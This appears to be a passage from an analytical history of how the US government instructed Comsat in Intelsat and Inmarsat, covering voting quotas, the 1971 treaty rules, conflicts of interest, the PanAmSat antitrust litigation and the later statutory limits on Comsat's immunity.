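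The sequence may also have been unfair to other companies. A decision on a section 214 application has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which gives interested parties notice and a chance to be heard, but the agencies and Comsat settled instructions informally and off the record. If the instruction of 7 September in effect decided the application, a cable company that opposed the satellites lost its case in meetings it could not attend. Staats considered this a possible violation, depending on whether the instruction was binding.

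Comsat still needed the Commission's permission for later steps. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (1989), for example, deals with Comsat's March 1987 application to take part in launching and testing a modified satellite of the Intelsat V family. Requiring permission to launch gives the Commission real control, but only after the satellite has been chosen.

### The proposed remedy and the 1978 Act

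Staats recommended that Congress amend the 1962 Act to rank the two authorities and put the licence before the vote. Congress was already working on the Inmarsat bill, and it answered the same questions in its own way in section 504 of the final Act.

| Question | Staats's proposal, March 1978 | Section 504, November 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Who instructs on foreign policy? | The President, with final authority | The President |
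| Who instructs on regulation? | The Commission, with final authority | The Commission, within its jurisdiction |
| When does the President prevail on a regulatory matter? | When he finds a clear, overriding national interest and issues a separate instruction | Whenever his instruction conflicts with the Commission's |
| Must the Commission license a facility before Comsat receives a final instruction to help build it? | Yes | Section 504 has no such rule |

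The Act removed the doubt about whether the President could give orders, since section 504(b) directs him to "issue such instructions" as the national interest and foreign policy require. It also gave him a simpler override than Staats had proposed, because he could overrule the Commission without making a special finding, though his instructions still had to meet that standard. The Commission could make recommendations to him and had to set up procedures for the continuing review of Comsat's work as Signatory.

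Congress left out the rule that would have prevented a repeat of Intelsat V, so under section 504 the Commission could still approve a vote for new equipment before considering whether Comsat should invest in it. The section was also part of a law on maritime satellites. A lawyer might have argued that its reference to "international entities" included Intelsat, but Congress did not rewrite section 201, which still gave the President a power of "supervision" over Comsat's work in Intelsat.

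The GAO returned to the subject that August, when the House subcommittee was considering a much wider bill to replace the existing communications laws. Under that bill, the President would have instructed Comsat in all the satellite organisations, with recommendations from a new regulatory commission. Birkle (1978), in *Coordination, Policy Developments and Implementation for International Telecommunications Facilities*, testified for the GAO that these recommendations should bind Comsat unless the President definitely rejected them for reasons of national interest or foreign policy. He also wanted the law to keep final authority in the Office of the President, because the old disagreements between agencies could start again if the President delegated it to a department.

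This was good advice in principle, but following the procurement of communications satellites is a lot to expect of a President's office. The work stayed with the agencies. A later GAO report lists the State and Commerce departments and the Commission as the three that instructed Comsat in its role as representative.

### What an instruction cannot do

The agencies depended heavily on Comsat to know what to put in their instructions, a problem that a clear chain of command would not have solved. An OTP official told Staats's staff that the government could not keep up with all the information the company handled daily. Commission officials complained that the information they received was incomplete and that they had too little time to evaluate it, so they felt they lacked control over Comsat. A State Department official was less worried. He thought that Comsat was likely to dominate when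 the government got involved in details, but that the two sides dealt as equals on broad policy.

His distinction is useful, but the Intelsat V case shows its limits. Whether the consortium needed new satellites was a broad policy question, but the answer depended on traffic forecasts and the capacity of particular satellites. In early 1978, about seventeen months after the "no objection", a contractor working for OTP found a serious contradiction in Intelsat's documents. It cast doubt on a key assumption in the Commission's plan, that Intelsat V could carry the expected transatlantic traffic.

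Instructions also tend to come late. The 1966 procedure tied them to the agenda, and by the time a satellite is on an agenda, the engineers have designed it and the members have made their plans. But earlier instructions were not enough. The government first asked for a plan two years before the vote on Intelsat V, and kept asking. Comsat could put the request to the Board, but the government could not instruct the other governors. In July 1976 the government threatened to withhold Comsat's support, probably the strongest pressure available to it, but dropped the threat by September. OTP told the Commission in August 1977 that neither instructions nor licensing let the United States directly control the construction of Intelsat's satellites.

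The process also left little record. Officials from the State Department and the Commission said nobody kept minutes of their meetings with Comsat. The letters show what the government told the company to do, but they don't necessarily show what Comsat had asked for, which agency had objected or why an agency had conceded. This makes it hard for a legislature or a court to tell whether the government chose how a company voted or only consented to the company's choice.

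There was some disagreement about whether Comsat had to obey its instructions. A Comsat official said the company accepted them as binding if they concerned foreign policy or the authorisation of facilities. On technical matters, such as which rocket Intelsat should use, it thought the government should not issue instructions, and it treated any it received as advice. But choosing a rocket can easily become a matter of foreign policy if the rockets come from different countries. A State Department official thought the legal force of instructions mattered less than the fact that Comsat and the government relied on each other to get things done in Intelsat. That fits what happened in September 1976, when Comsat negotiated over one clause of its instruction but did not challenge the government's right to send it.

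A government can get better information sooner by sending an official along with the company. The 1978 Act ordered the Commission to study Comsat's structure and activities, and the study concluded that Comsat's delegations to Intelsat and Inmarsat needed a government representative to make sure somebody represented the public interest. Quello (1980), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, supported sending the study to Congress but stressed that its conclusions were tentative, and he doubted that such a representative was "necessary or even desirable".

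## How are votes and money divided among the national entities?

The more votes an entity had, the more its government gained by instructing it. In Intelsat, an entity's votes followed its investment share, which the 1964 agreements called its quota. A member with a quota of 6 per cent paid 6 per cent of the cost of the satellites, owned 6 per cent of them and had 6 per cent of the votes. The definitive agreements of 1971 weakened the link between investment and votes, so that the largest investor could no longer outvote everyone else.

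### The quotas of 1964

There was no satellite traffic to measure in 1964, so the negotiators estimated future use from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The UK Foreign Office printed the resulting list of quotas as an annex to the Special Agreement. Comsat had 61.0 per cent, Britain's Postmaster General 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The Vatican had the smallest quota, at 0.05 per cent. A Signatory needed 1.5 per cent to have its own representative on the committee that ran the system. Ten of the nineteen Signatories had less than that and could be represented only by forming groups whose combined quotas reached 1.5 per cent.

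Three blocs shared the votes. Comsat had 61, the fifteen European members had 30.5 between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority of the votes cast decided ordinary business, so Comsat could decide it alone. But on fourteen matters listed in Article V, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. These included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, the charges, launches, contracts above $500,000 and Comsat's fee as manager.

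Comsat had 61 votes, so a listed decision needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes between them and could not pass such a decision without Comsat. Comsat could not pass one alone either, and even with Canada, Australia and Japan it was 4 votes short. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply those votes, as could two or three of the smaller European members together. The Europeans could therefore block a listed decision if they all voted together, but not if one of their three largest members sided with Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan.

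For some decisions this protection lasted only sixty days. If the committee had not agreed by then, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5, which was the combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan. Comsat and those three could then go ahead over the objection of every European member.

The sixty-day rule covered only the choice of satellites for the basic global coverage planned for 1967, and the budgets, contracts and launches for that phase and the experimental one before it. For charges, new members' quotas, Comsat's fee and all later satellites, the requirement stayed at 12.5 however long the committee argued. Forethought describes the rule as preventing the Europeans from blocking something permanently, which is right for the early system but makes the rule sound broader than it was.

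The Europeans could not have prevented a meeting by walking out, because the quorum was also the largest member's vote plus 8.5. If all fifteen had stayed away, the other four members would still have had exactly enough votes to meet.

### A majority that newcomers could not remove

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, could join Intelsat later. When one did, the existing members' quotas shrank in proportion, but Article XII(c) limited the newcomers' combined original quotas to 17 per cent. At that limit, the founders would keep 83 per cent of their original quotas.

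| | Original list | Newcomers at 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Votes needed for a listed decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |

Comsat's minimum share was 61 × 0.83, or 50.63 per cent, a majority by less than one percentage point. The real minimum was probably slightly higher, because each new member also diluted the shares of those that had joined shortly before it. If seventeen members had joined one after another at 1 per cent each, Comsat would have kept about 51.4 per cent.

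Forethought instead gives an American share of 60.1 per cent at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. These figures are inconsistent, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9, which would have left Comsat without a majority. The annex gives 61.0 in both the British print and the copy in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *List of Documents* (1969), so 60.1 may be 61.0 with two digits swapped. The mistake doesn't affect Forethought's main point, that the United States had a guaranteed majority, but anyone borrowing the formula for a new organisation would need to start from 61.

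Dilution weakened the Europeans more than it weakened Comsat. If newcomers held 5 per cent, Comsat would have 57.95 votes and a listed decision would need 70.45. The Europeans would have just under 29, leaving 71 for everyone else, so Comsat could win without any European votes if all the other members supported it. On these figures, the Europeans lost their collective veto once newcomers held between 4 and 5 per cent. At the full 17 per cent, Comsat and the newcomers could have carried any listed decision even if all the other founders opposed it.

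These calculations describe bargaining strength, and actual votes may never have split this way. Forethought notes that the committee took most decisions unanimously. But representatives have less reason to hold a vote when they can work out who would win it.

### The definitive rules of 1971

The three decision-making bodies under the definitive agreements had different voting rules. In the Assembly of Parties, which normally met every two years, each state had one vote, and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

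The annual Meeting of Signatories also gave each Signatory one vote, under Article VIII(e) of INTELSAT's copy of the treaty. Forethought's table instead describes the voting as weighted by usage. The Meeting decided whether to raise the ceiling on Intelsat's capital. With equal votes, the small investors could refuse an increase, but they could not force one on the large investors because the Meeting could act only on a recommendation from the Board of Governors.

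Weighted voting remained on the Board, which bought the satellites and set the charges. At first, a Signatory or group of Signatories needed a share at least as large as that of the thirteenth largest investor to send a Governor. The Meeting then adjusted the minimum each year to keep the number of Governors at about twenty. Five or more small Signatories from the same region could also send a Governor together, however little they had invested, with a limit of two such Governors per region and five in all.

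A Governor's votes came from the investment share he represented, with two adjustments in Article IX. The first limited which traffic counted towards votes. International traffic counted, as did domestic traffic that crossed the high seas or another country's territory, such as American calls to Hawaii. Most other domestic traffic increased a Signatory's investment share but not its votes.

Second, no Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total vote. The treaty names no country, but only Comsat was near the limit. The other Governors shared any excess equally. If Comsat's traffic had entitled it to 52 per cent on a Board of twenty, each of the other nineteen Governors would have gained about 0.63 of a percentage point. That would have been a large increase for a Governor with 1 per cent but a small one for a Governor with 10 per cent. The cap did not apply to capital, so Comsat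 would still have paid for 52 per cent of the satellites.

### Could a member with 40 per cent block a decision alone?

The Board also had to try for unanimity. If it failed, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave it two ways to approve a matter of substance, under Article IX(j):

- at least four Governors voted in favour, and they held at least two-thirds of the total votes; or
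- all the Governors except three voted in favour, whatever share of the votes they held.

In a hypothetical Board of twenty governors voting on a new satellite, Governor A has 40 per cent of the vote and opposes the purchase. The other nineteen have 60 per cent between them, and any who side with A have 2 per cent each.

| Governors against | Governors in favour | Share of votes in favour | Result |
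|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 19 | 60% | Passes |
| A and two others | 17 | 56% | Passes |
| A and three others | 16 | 54% | Fails |

A cannot block the purchase alone. Without A, the supporters cannot reach two-thirds of the votes, but the purchase also passes if at least seventeen of the twenty Governors are in favour. A therefore needs three other Governors to withhold their support, and the three smallest would be enough. They could vote against, abstain or be absent, because the second rule requires seventeen votes in favour however many Governors take part.

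This was still a strong position for Comsat, which could block a decision if only three of the other nineteen Governors withheld their support. But getting a decision passed was harder than under the interim rules, when Comsat could settle ordinary business alone. Every substantive question now required either two-thirds of the votes or nearly all the Governors. To reach two-thirds with its 40 per cent, Comsat needed at least three other Governors with another 26.7 per cent between them. Procedural questions were decided by a simple majority, with one vote for each Governor present and voting. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural, but two-thirds of the Governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule him.

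### Capital, charges and returns

Under the interim agreements, each Signatory paid its quota of the estimated $200 million. Comsat's share was $122 million, Britain's $16.8 million and the Vatican's $100,000. Comsat, as manager, told the committee when the money would be due, and the committee then called on the Signatories to pay in proportion to their quotas. Late payments carried 6 per cent interest.

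No Signatory had to contribute to costs above $200 million. If one declined, the others could take up its share, and the quotas changed accordingly. A Signatory could therefore limit its spending, but doing so reduced its vote. If additional contributions would have taken the total above $300 million, the Signatories had to hold a special conference before the committee could decide.

Signatories also hoped to get some of the money back as orders for their own industries. Under Article X, when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, the committee was to spread contracts among the member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. A country whose firms could not match the best bid had no claim to a contract.

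The Signatories co-owned the satellites directly. A legal paper in the 1969 conference statements published by INTELSAT explains that each Signatory had rights and duties under the consortium's contracts in proportion to its quota. This applied even to $25 million of contracts that the committee's chairman had signed on its behalf. The 1971 treaty made Intelsat a legal person that could own property and sign contracts itself. Each Signatory then owned a financial interest in Intelsat equal to its investment share of the organisation's value.

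Both sets of agreements separated a member's payments as a user from its returns as an investor. Under the 1964 formula, the committee set a price per unit of satellite capacity that would normally cover repayment of the capital, a return on it, and the cost of running the system. The first two parts went back to the Signatories in proportion to their quotas, and the third paid the operating expenses.

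Suppose three Signatories build a system for $100 million and use all its capacity. One year's charges must cover $10 million in capital repayment, a $14 million return on capital and $6 million in running costs, or $30 million in all.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment share | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Capital paid in | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| Share of use | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Charges paid for the year | $15m | $6m | $9m |
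| Capital repaid and return received | $12m | $7.2m | $4.8m |
| Net result for the year | pays $3m | receives $1.2m | pays $4.2m |

A's use matches its investment, so its return on capital is its own money coming back, and its net cost is half the running costs. B has invested more than it uses, and C in effect pays B for the extra capital. The 1964 agreement let Signatories keep money they would otherwise have paid out and received back, to avoid pointless transfers. A Signatory in A's position earned a real return only when it charged its own customers enough to cover the satellite charges, or when non-members bought capacity.

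Under the 1964 quotas, the three could go on like this indefinitely, because the quotas were based on forecasts and did not change with actual traffic. The 1971 treaty corrected this by matching each Signatory's investment share to its percentage of all use. At the next adjustment, B's share would fall from 30 to 20 per cent and C's would rise from 20 to 30. The system would be worth $90 million after the first repayment of capital, so C would pay $9 million for its extra ten percentage points and B would receive that amount. Their votes would also change when the next annual Meeting of Signatories opened.

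The adjustment was fair to heavy users, but it required a telephone company with growing traffic to invest more capital. The treaty allowed exceptions, in which a Signatory received a smaller or larger share than its use implied. Light users had to keep a minimum share even if they stopped using the satellites. For some small members this share was 0.05 per cent, the same as the Vatican's original quota.

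### Inmarsat and Intersputnik

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, though it sent an observer to the 1969 negotiations. He addressed the committee on the organisation's structure, according to the list of documents from the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference. Votes based on international telephone traffic would have given the Soviet Union little influence because, as Forethought points out, most of its long-distance communication was domestic.

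Inmarsat, the organisation for ships, better suited the Soviet Union, which had a large merchant fleet. The Soviet designated entity sat with Comsat on Inmarsat's Council from the beginning. Inmarsat's Convention gave the Council twenty-two seats, eighteen for the largest investors and four that the Assembly filled to improve the geographical balance. Substantive decisions needed the support of a majority of the representatives, together holding two-thirds of the votes.

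A Signatory could normally cast at most a quarter of the votes, which was not enough to block a decision alone. But the Council, unlike Intelsat's Board, had no rule that let a large enough number of representatives override the weight of the votes against them. Two Signatories with 25 and 10 per cent could therefore stop a purchase that all the others wanted, whereas on Intelsat's Board they would have lost. Inmarsat's rules limited any single government's entity more strictly but protected a small group of large investors better. This probably suited a body with two rival powers, since neither could control it and neither was likely to be outvoted on an expensive decision unless that decision had considerable support among the other Signatories.

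Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival to Intelsat, gave every member state one vote on its governing board, whatever it had contributed, so the Soviet Union formally had no more say than Mongolia. But the Soviet Union supplied the satellites and rockets, and a member that disliked its plans could hardly buy the same service from anyone else in the organisation. A member that controls the supply gives up little by agreeing to equal votes. Forethought describes Intersputnik as tiny compared with Intelsat, but this is weak evidence against equal voting, because Intersputnik's members had less international traffic and the Soviet Union was behind in the technology.

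| Design | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Intelsat: votes by quota, American majority | A quick agreement, early finance and firm American control | Little say for small members, and a promise to renegotiate |
| Definitive Intelsat: equal votes in two bodies, weighted votes on the Board with a 40 per cent cap | Wider acceptance, with investors still in charge of purchases | Years of negotiation, and the end of Comsat's majority |
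| Inmarsat: weighted votes, normally with a 25 per cent cap | Soviet and American capital in one system | No single leading state, and easier blocking by a few large investors |
| Intersputnik: one vote for each state | Formal equality | Votes that bore no relation to who supplied the system |

Weighted votes made it easier to raise money in both Intelsat and Inmarsat, because members who paid almost nothing could not take control of the spending from those who paid most. Forethought reports that the United States kept the United Nations and the developing countries out of the first Intelsat negotiations partly because it expected them to demand one vote for each nation.

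### Was the bargain of 1964 kept?

The Europeans accepted Comsat's majority in 1964 because it was supposed to be temporary. According to Forethought, they had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans had reason to put off the permanent settlement until they were stronger. The American negotiators expected they would have to make promises about the later agreement in exchange for early control, and they meant to make the interim period last as long as possible.

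Article IX required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The members were to aim to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The conditions for that agreement were fairly loose. It had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every party some part in general policy. The members made no commitment to reduce Comsat's vote or replace it as manager.

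The first steps happened on time, with the committee reporting in December 1968 and the conference opening on 24 February 1969. Intelsat had grown a great deal by then, and Guatemala became its sixty-eighth member during the conference. According to an interview in the COMSAT History Project, the larger membership was more interested in making Intelsat a truly international body.

Under the conference's provisional rules, each country had a single delegation with one vote, regardless of its quota, and two-thirds of the delegations could adopt the final text. The United States therefore had one vote at the conference, the same as Monaco, although Comsat could outvote all the other members combined in the committee.

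The United States still had some protection. Under Article XV, the interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so Comsat kept its majority while the talks continued. Even after a two-thirds vote, the new treaty could take effect under its Article XX only when two-thirds of the interim members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, had joined. Since Comsat had more than half of the quotas, no treaty could replace the interim agreement without American consent.

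The talks took more than two years. After a second conference in early 1970, a working group drafted an agreement based on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. A third conference settled the text in May 1971, and the agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, just over three years after the target date. Comsat had a majority for about eight and a half years instead of the five and a half that the timetable implied.

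The United States kept its promises to negotiate and to give all members a part in general policy, though it did so late. It also eventually gave up Comsat's majority, sole veto and job as manager, none of which the 1964 text required. The interim rules would have let the United States refuse with little harm to itself. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was deliberate, because sixty-odd governments would have been slow to rewrite an organisation's constitution anyway.

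The delay affected what the other members received. Forethought argues that the United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. Intelsat had chosen synchronous satellites and completed its global coverage four years before the 40 per cent cap took effect.

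## What happens when the entity's interests differ from its government's?

While Comsat held its majority in Intelsat, it represented the United States on the committee, owned more than half of the satellites, managed the system for all the members, and sold satellite circuits to American telephone companies as a regulated carrier.

When the committee considered a new satellite, Comsat had four roles in the decision. As the American representative, it was supposed to vote as US foreign policy required. As the largest owner, it would pay more than half the price, which gave it a reason to be cautious. As a carrier, it earned a return on its invested capital, so it had a reason to spend generously if its regulator, the FCC, let it count the satellite's cost as part of that capital. As manager, it had recommended the satellite and would place the contract.

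### A manager with most of the votes

The other members had good grounds for objecting to Comsat as manager. The committee was supposed to supervise Comsat, but Comsat had more votes on it than all the other members combined. Comsat also placed the contracts, and a European government that suspected it of favoring American suppliers would have found the suspicion hard to prove or dismiss.

Comsat could reply that bad management would cost it more than any other member. Under the original quotas, a wasted million dollars cost Comsat $610,000 and Britain $84,000. Comsat also needed other members' votes for the larger decisions. This is a good answer to a charge of waste but a weaker one on the choice of suppliers, because an overpriced contract with an American firm might still suit the United States, and Comsat might recover its share of the cost from American callers.

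The definitive agreements dealt with the complaint by taking management away from Comsat, in a handover that ran from 1973 to 1979. Comsat kept its other roles. By about the end of 1984 it had 24 per cent of the Board's votes, still the largest block, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*.

In his 1985 master's thesis, *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat*, Shifflet argues that the American government had expected Comsat to run the system indefinitely and had no plan for its smaller role. He suggests that Comsat looked for other revenue because it had lost its majority, and that it moved the resources it had used as manager into other businesses. But he also argues that a profit-making company with Comsat's freedom and technical lead would have expanded anyway. If so, the loss of the management role explains less of Comsat's expansion.

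By December 1972, before the handover began, the FCC was already setting conditions on a plan for Comsat to lease satellite capacity to AT&T. COMSAT (1973) reported that the regulators were worried about a conflict of interest because the two companies had "interlocking relationships". But Comsat had known since May 1971 that it would lose the management and may have been preparing for that, so the dates don't settle the question.

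Comsat's new businesses created another possible conflict. Shifflet reports that in 1979 the FCC was concerned that they might affect Comsat's ability to meet its responsibilities to Intelsat. The next year it proposed splitting Comsat into two corporations, one for Intelsat and the other for everything else. A 1983 House bill would have made the split and given the government more control over the Intelsat side.

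### Private rivals to Intelsat

The clearest clash between Comsat and its government came in the same years. In March 1983 the Orion Satellite Corporation asked the FCC for permission to run its own satellite service across the North Atlantic. The FCC lists four more applications by the end of May 1984, the last from Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat), founded by Reynold Anselmo. At the Reagan administration's request, the FCC held the applications while officials argued over policy. In a White House memorandum, *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting*, Roberts (1983) called Orion's application "very controversial" and warned that approval would be the "first breach" in Intelsat's profitable position.

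Comsat had a commercial interest in refusing. It was the only company that sold Intelsat capacity to American carriers, so it would lose any customer who moved to a private satellite. The government, after years of supporting a single global system, was moving toward allowing private satellites.

At Intelsat's Meeting of Signatories in April 1984, Comsat, which represented the United States, voted against its own government's position. Keenan (1996), in the court opinion *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp*, records that the Signatories unanimously agreed not to sponsor separate systems, with Comsat voting in favour. At the same meeting, on the State Department's direction, Comsat also presented a statement of the American position, which supported competition from separate systems.

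Keenan does not record whether anyone had instructed Comsat on the vote. Two months later, Comsat's president, Irving Goldstein, began testifying to a House committee. He said the resolution expressed the frustration of Comsat's treaty partners and was not a decision to boycott anyone. The Signatories reaffirmed the resolution in 1985 and 1986.

That November, President Reagan (1984) formally determined in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest". Keenan's opinion presents the Signatories' resolution as a response to this determination, but the resolution came seven months earlier. Reagan relied on the 1962 Act, which had authorised Comsat, to approve competition with the consortium Comsat had joined.

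The determination is a few sentences long. It directed the Secretaries of State and Commerce to give the FCC criteria for the new systems and committed the United States to consult Intelsat about each one, but it gave Comsat no orders.

The criteria protected much of Intelsat's business. Except in emergencies, the new companies could sell or lease capacity only for communications that did not connect to the public telephone network. At least one foreign authority had to authorise the service. The United States then had to consult Intelsat under Article XIV(d) of the treaty, to check that the system was technically compatible and would not cause "significant economic harm". The FCC would not grant a final licence until this consultation was complete.

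The consultation put Comsat in an awkward position. The State Department represented the United States in the Assembly of Parties, but Comsat sat on the Board of Governors, which also took part in the consultation. PanAmSat therefore had to submit its plans to a body in which its main American competitor had the largest vote. PanAmSat still passed the consultation. The FCC gave preliminary approval in September 1985 and final approval two years later, for a launch in June 1988.

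### An instruction required by statute

Private competition also put pressure on Intelsat's prices. Intelsat charged the same rates on every route, so a private company could choose a busy route, where each circuit might be cheap to provide, and undercut Intelsat there. Intelsat would then want to lower its price on that route, but its rivals would suspect that the new price was below cost and that customers on other routes were paying the difference.

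In August 1985 Congress tried to allow the first practice and prevent the second through the *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1986 and 1987*. Section 146 required the United States to support amending Article V(d) of the treaty to let Intelsat set cost-based rates for individual routes in exceptional circumstances. The Secretary of State had to consult Comsat and the Secretary of Commerce on the form of the amendment.

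The same section provided that the Secretary of State, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the chairman of the FCC, "shall instruct the United States signatory" to ensure that Intelsat supplied enough documentation, including its revenues and costs, to verify that the rates were cost-based. Interested parties, which would have included companies like PanAmSat, were to receive this documentation promptly, as far as possible.

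Congress went further here than in 1962, when it left any instructions to the President. This time it chose the subject of an instruction and made the instruction compulsory. But the instruction concerned evidence and did not tell Comsat how to vote on any particular rate. Nor could Comsat really ensure that Intelsat produced its accounts, since it could only cast its own votes and try to persuade others.

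Section 146 also covered what would happen if the Assembly failed to recommend a separate system and the President wanted to go ahead anyway. Comsat had no power in this procedure to stop the President. The Secretary of State had to send Congress a report with his foreign policy reasons and a plan for limiting the damage to Intelsat. Sixty days after Congress received the report, the Secretary had to tell the FCC whether the United States had met its treaty obligations.

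### PanAmSat sues

Inmarsat's Article 4 protected a government from its entity's debts under the operating agreement, but it did not help an outsider who claimed that a Signatory's vote had damaged its business. In July 1989 PanAmSat and Anselmo sued Comsat under the antitrust laws, in a case named after another of Anselmo's companies, Alpha Lyracom Space Communications.

The plaintiffs alleged that Comsat and the other Signatories had used Intelsat to boycott separate systems, delay consultations, buy excess satellite capacity and set prices without regard to cost. They also accused Comsat of acts outside Intelsat's meetings, such as refusing to do business with PanAmSat and telling PanAmSat's potential customers that it would not have capacity in time. Judge John Keenan dismissed the complaint in 1990, ruling that Comsat was immune.

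The appeal depended on whether Comsat, a Signatory, could also be a representative of a Party. The 1976 Headquarters Agreement between the United States and Intelsat made "the representatives of the Parties and of the Signatories" immune from suit for official acts, but did not mention Signatories themselves.

Newman (1991), in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation*, held for the federal appeals court in New York that the Headquarters Agreement gave immunity to Signatories themselves, not only to their representatives. He conceded that PanAmSat's narrower reading had some force, since the drafters could easily have written "Signatories" if they meant them, and the neighbouring paragraphs arguably applied only to human beings. But the agreement carried out a treaty that required governments to give immunity to both Signatories and their representatives.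 He also found no sign that anyone had wanted the result of PanAmSat's reading, which would have protected Intelsat, the member states and every individual delegate but left a company like Comsat exposed.

Newman also reasoned that Congress, having required Comsat to take part in Intelsat under the executive branch's direction, could not have meant to expose it to antitrust liability for doing so. He compared this with cases in which private parties act at the direction of state officials and share their immunity. The 1962 Act required Comsat's activities to be consistent with the antitrust laws, but he held that this clause applied only to Comsat as a carrier. Congress had worried that the telephone companies that owned Comsat's shares would use the company against their domestic competitors.

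Comsat was therefore immune for its acts as Signatory but not for those as carrier. PanAmSat had tried to distinguish acts that Comsat took alone from those it took with others. Newman rejected this distinction because Comsat could be acting as Signatory even when it acted alone. The court let PanAmSat rewrite its complaint around Comsat's conduct as carrier, but warned it against relabelling the old allegations.

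Newman reasoned that Comsat needed protection because the government gave it directions, but his rule protected everything Comsat did as Signatory, including any acts the government had not directed or even heard of. His reasoning doesn't support a rule that broad. A company has a fair claim not to be punished for following orders, but a much weaker one when it chose its own vote and made money from it.

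The Headquarters Agreement gave the government one possible remedy. It let Parties waive their representatives' immunity, so if Comsat was a Party's representative, the United States could presumably have exposed it to lawsuits. Keenan found that nobody had waived Comsat's immunity.

PanAmSat tried again with a complaint that described all of Comsat's conduct as outside its role as Signatory. The two sides questioned more than thirty-five current and former Comsat employees and exchanged over 330,000 pages of documents. But Keenan would not allow questions about the Signatories' resolutions, even as evidence of Comsat's motives as a carrier. He held that a court should not decide whether Comsat was doing its job as Signatory properly, because Congress had given that task to the executive. PanAmSat objected that this let Comsat use its Signatory role to hide plans for illegal conduct. Keenan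 replied that the immunity covered antitrust suits, not criminal prosecution.

The district judge ruled for Comsat in 1996, and the Second Circuit upheld his rulings on the resolutions in 1997 (*Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation*). Thirteen years after the April 1984 vote, the litigation had not established whether the State Department had instructed, permitted or failed to prevent it.

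### Immunity for a written instruction

Congress narrowed the protection in March 2000, in a law that promoted the privatisation of the satellite organisations. The U.S. Senate had argued in a 1999 report that one competitor should no longer have the advantage of an intergovernmental structure with privileges and immunities. It wanted Comsat to become a normal commercial company.

The new rule is section 765a(b) of title 47, printed in the U.S. Code's *Encouraging market access and privatization* and the sections that follow it. It first removes any privilege or immunity under federal or state law that Comsat had because it was a Signatory, whatever another law or an executive agreement might provide. It then gives back a smaller protection, for an act that meets four conditions:

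1. Comsat, or a successor in interest, took the action.
2. It did so in carrying out an instruction of the United States.
3. The instruction was specific and in writing.
4. The United States issued it in connection with Comsat's relationships and activities with foreign governments, international entities and the intergovernmental satellite organisations.

A telephone call would not be enough. A general policy like Reagan's determination would not be enough either, because it was in writing but contained no instruction to Comsat. The words "in carrying out" also limit the protection to what the instruction covers. If the State Department tells the company to obtain Intelsat's cost figures, the company is protected when it obtains them, but not if it then makes an agreement with other Signatories about prices.

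Where Comsat was liable for an act as Signatory or representative, the statute limited its payment to a share of the judgment equal to the percentage of Intelsat it owned when the activity began. If Comsat owned 20 per cent at that time and a court awarded $100 million, it would owe at most $20 million. Congress let Comsat keep its old immunity for anything it had done before 17 March 2000.

Cases about Intelsat had little time to arise under the statute, because Comsat stopped being a Signatory when Intelsat was privatised in July 2001. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the President's powers to supervise Comsat's foreign relationships and to instruct it on Inmarsat both lapsed in 2005.

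### When is the act the state's?

The statute suggests a test under which a designated entity's act is the state's to the extent that the state specifically instructed it, and otherwise the entity's own. Newman's point about companies that follow official directions lends this test some support, but he used a different rule in his decision. The two rules lead to different results for the acts in this dispute. The last column shows how the statute would apply if the same events had happened after March 2000.

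| Act | Newman's rule | Section 765a(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat presents the State Department's statement in April 1984 | Immune | Immune if the direction was specific and in writing |
| Comsat votes for the resolution with no instruction | Immune | Liable if the vote broke the law, up to its ownership share |
| Comsat, as a carrier, refuses to buy capacity from PanAmSat | Not immune | Not immune, with no cap |

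When a company's act is treated as the state's, section 765a(b) excuses the company without making the government liable in its place, and the government has its own sovereign immunity. An injured competitor might recover nothing from either, and would have to take its complaint to Congress. The test does not bind other members of the consortium, who count the vote as the American vote whether or not anyone in the U.S. government approved it.

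A vote cast without instructions is harder to judge when a government wants to avoid responsibility. This test attributes the vote to the company, but the government's silence can mean either that no official noticed the agenda item or that officials noticed it and were content to let the company take the blame. Staats found that the 1966 procedure never specified which matters called for an instruction, so an outsider could not tell which had happened. The government should at least answer for its supervision, which the 1962 Act made the President's duty. Otherwise it could get the vote it wanted, without answering for it, by withholding instructions.

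The September 1976 "no objection" letter on the Intelsat V satellites permitted Comsat to support the purchase but did not order it to, so on a strict reading the vote was still the company's own. A court might well disagree, because officials had considered that exact vote and cleared it. A company in that position would be safer asking for an order or accepting that the decision is its own.

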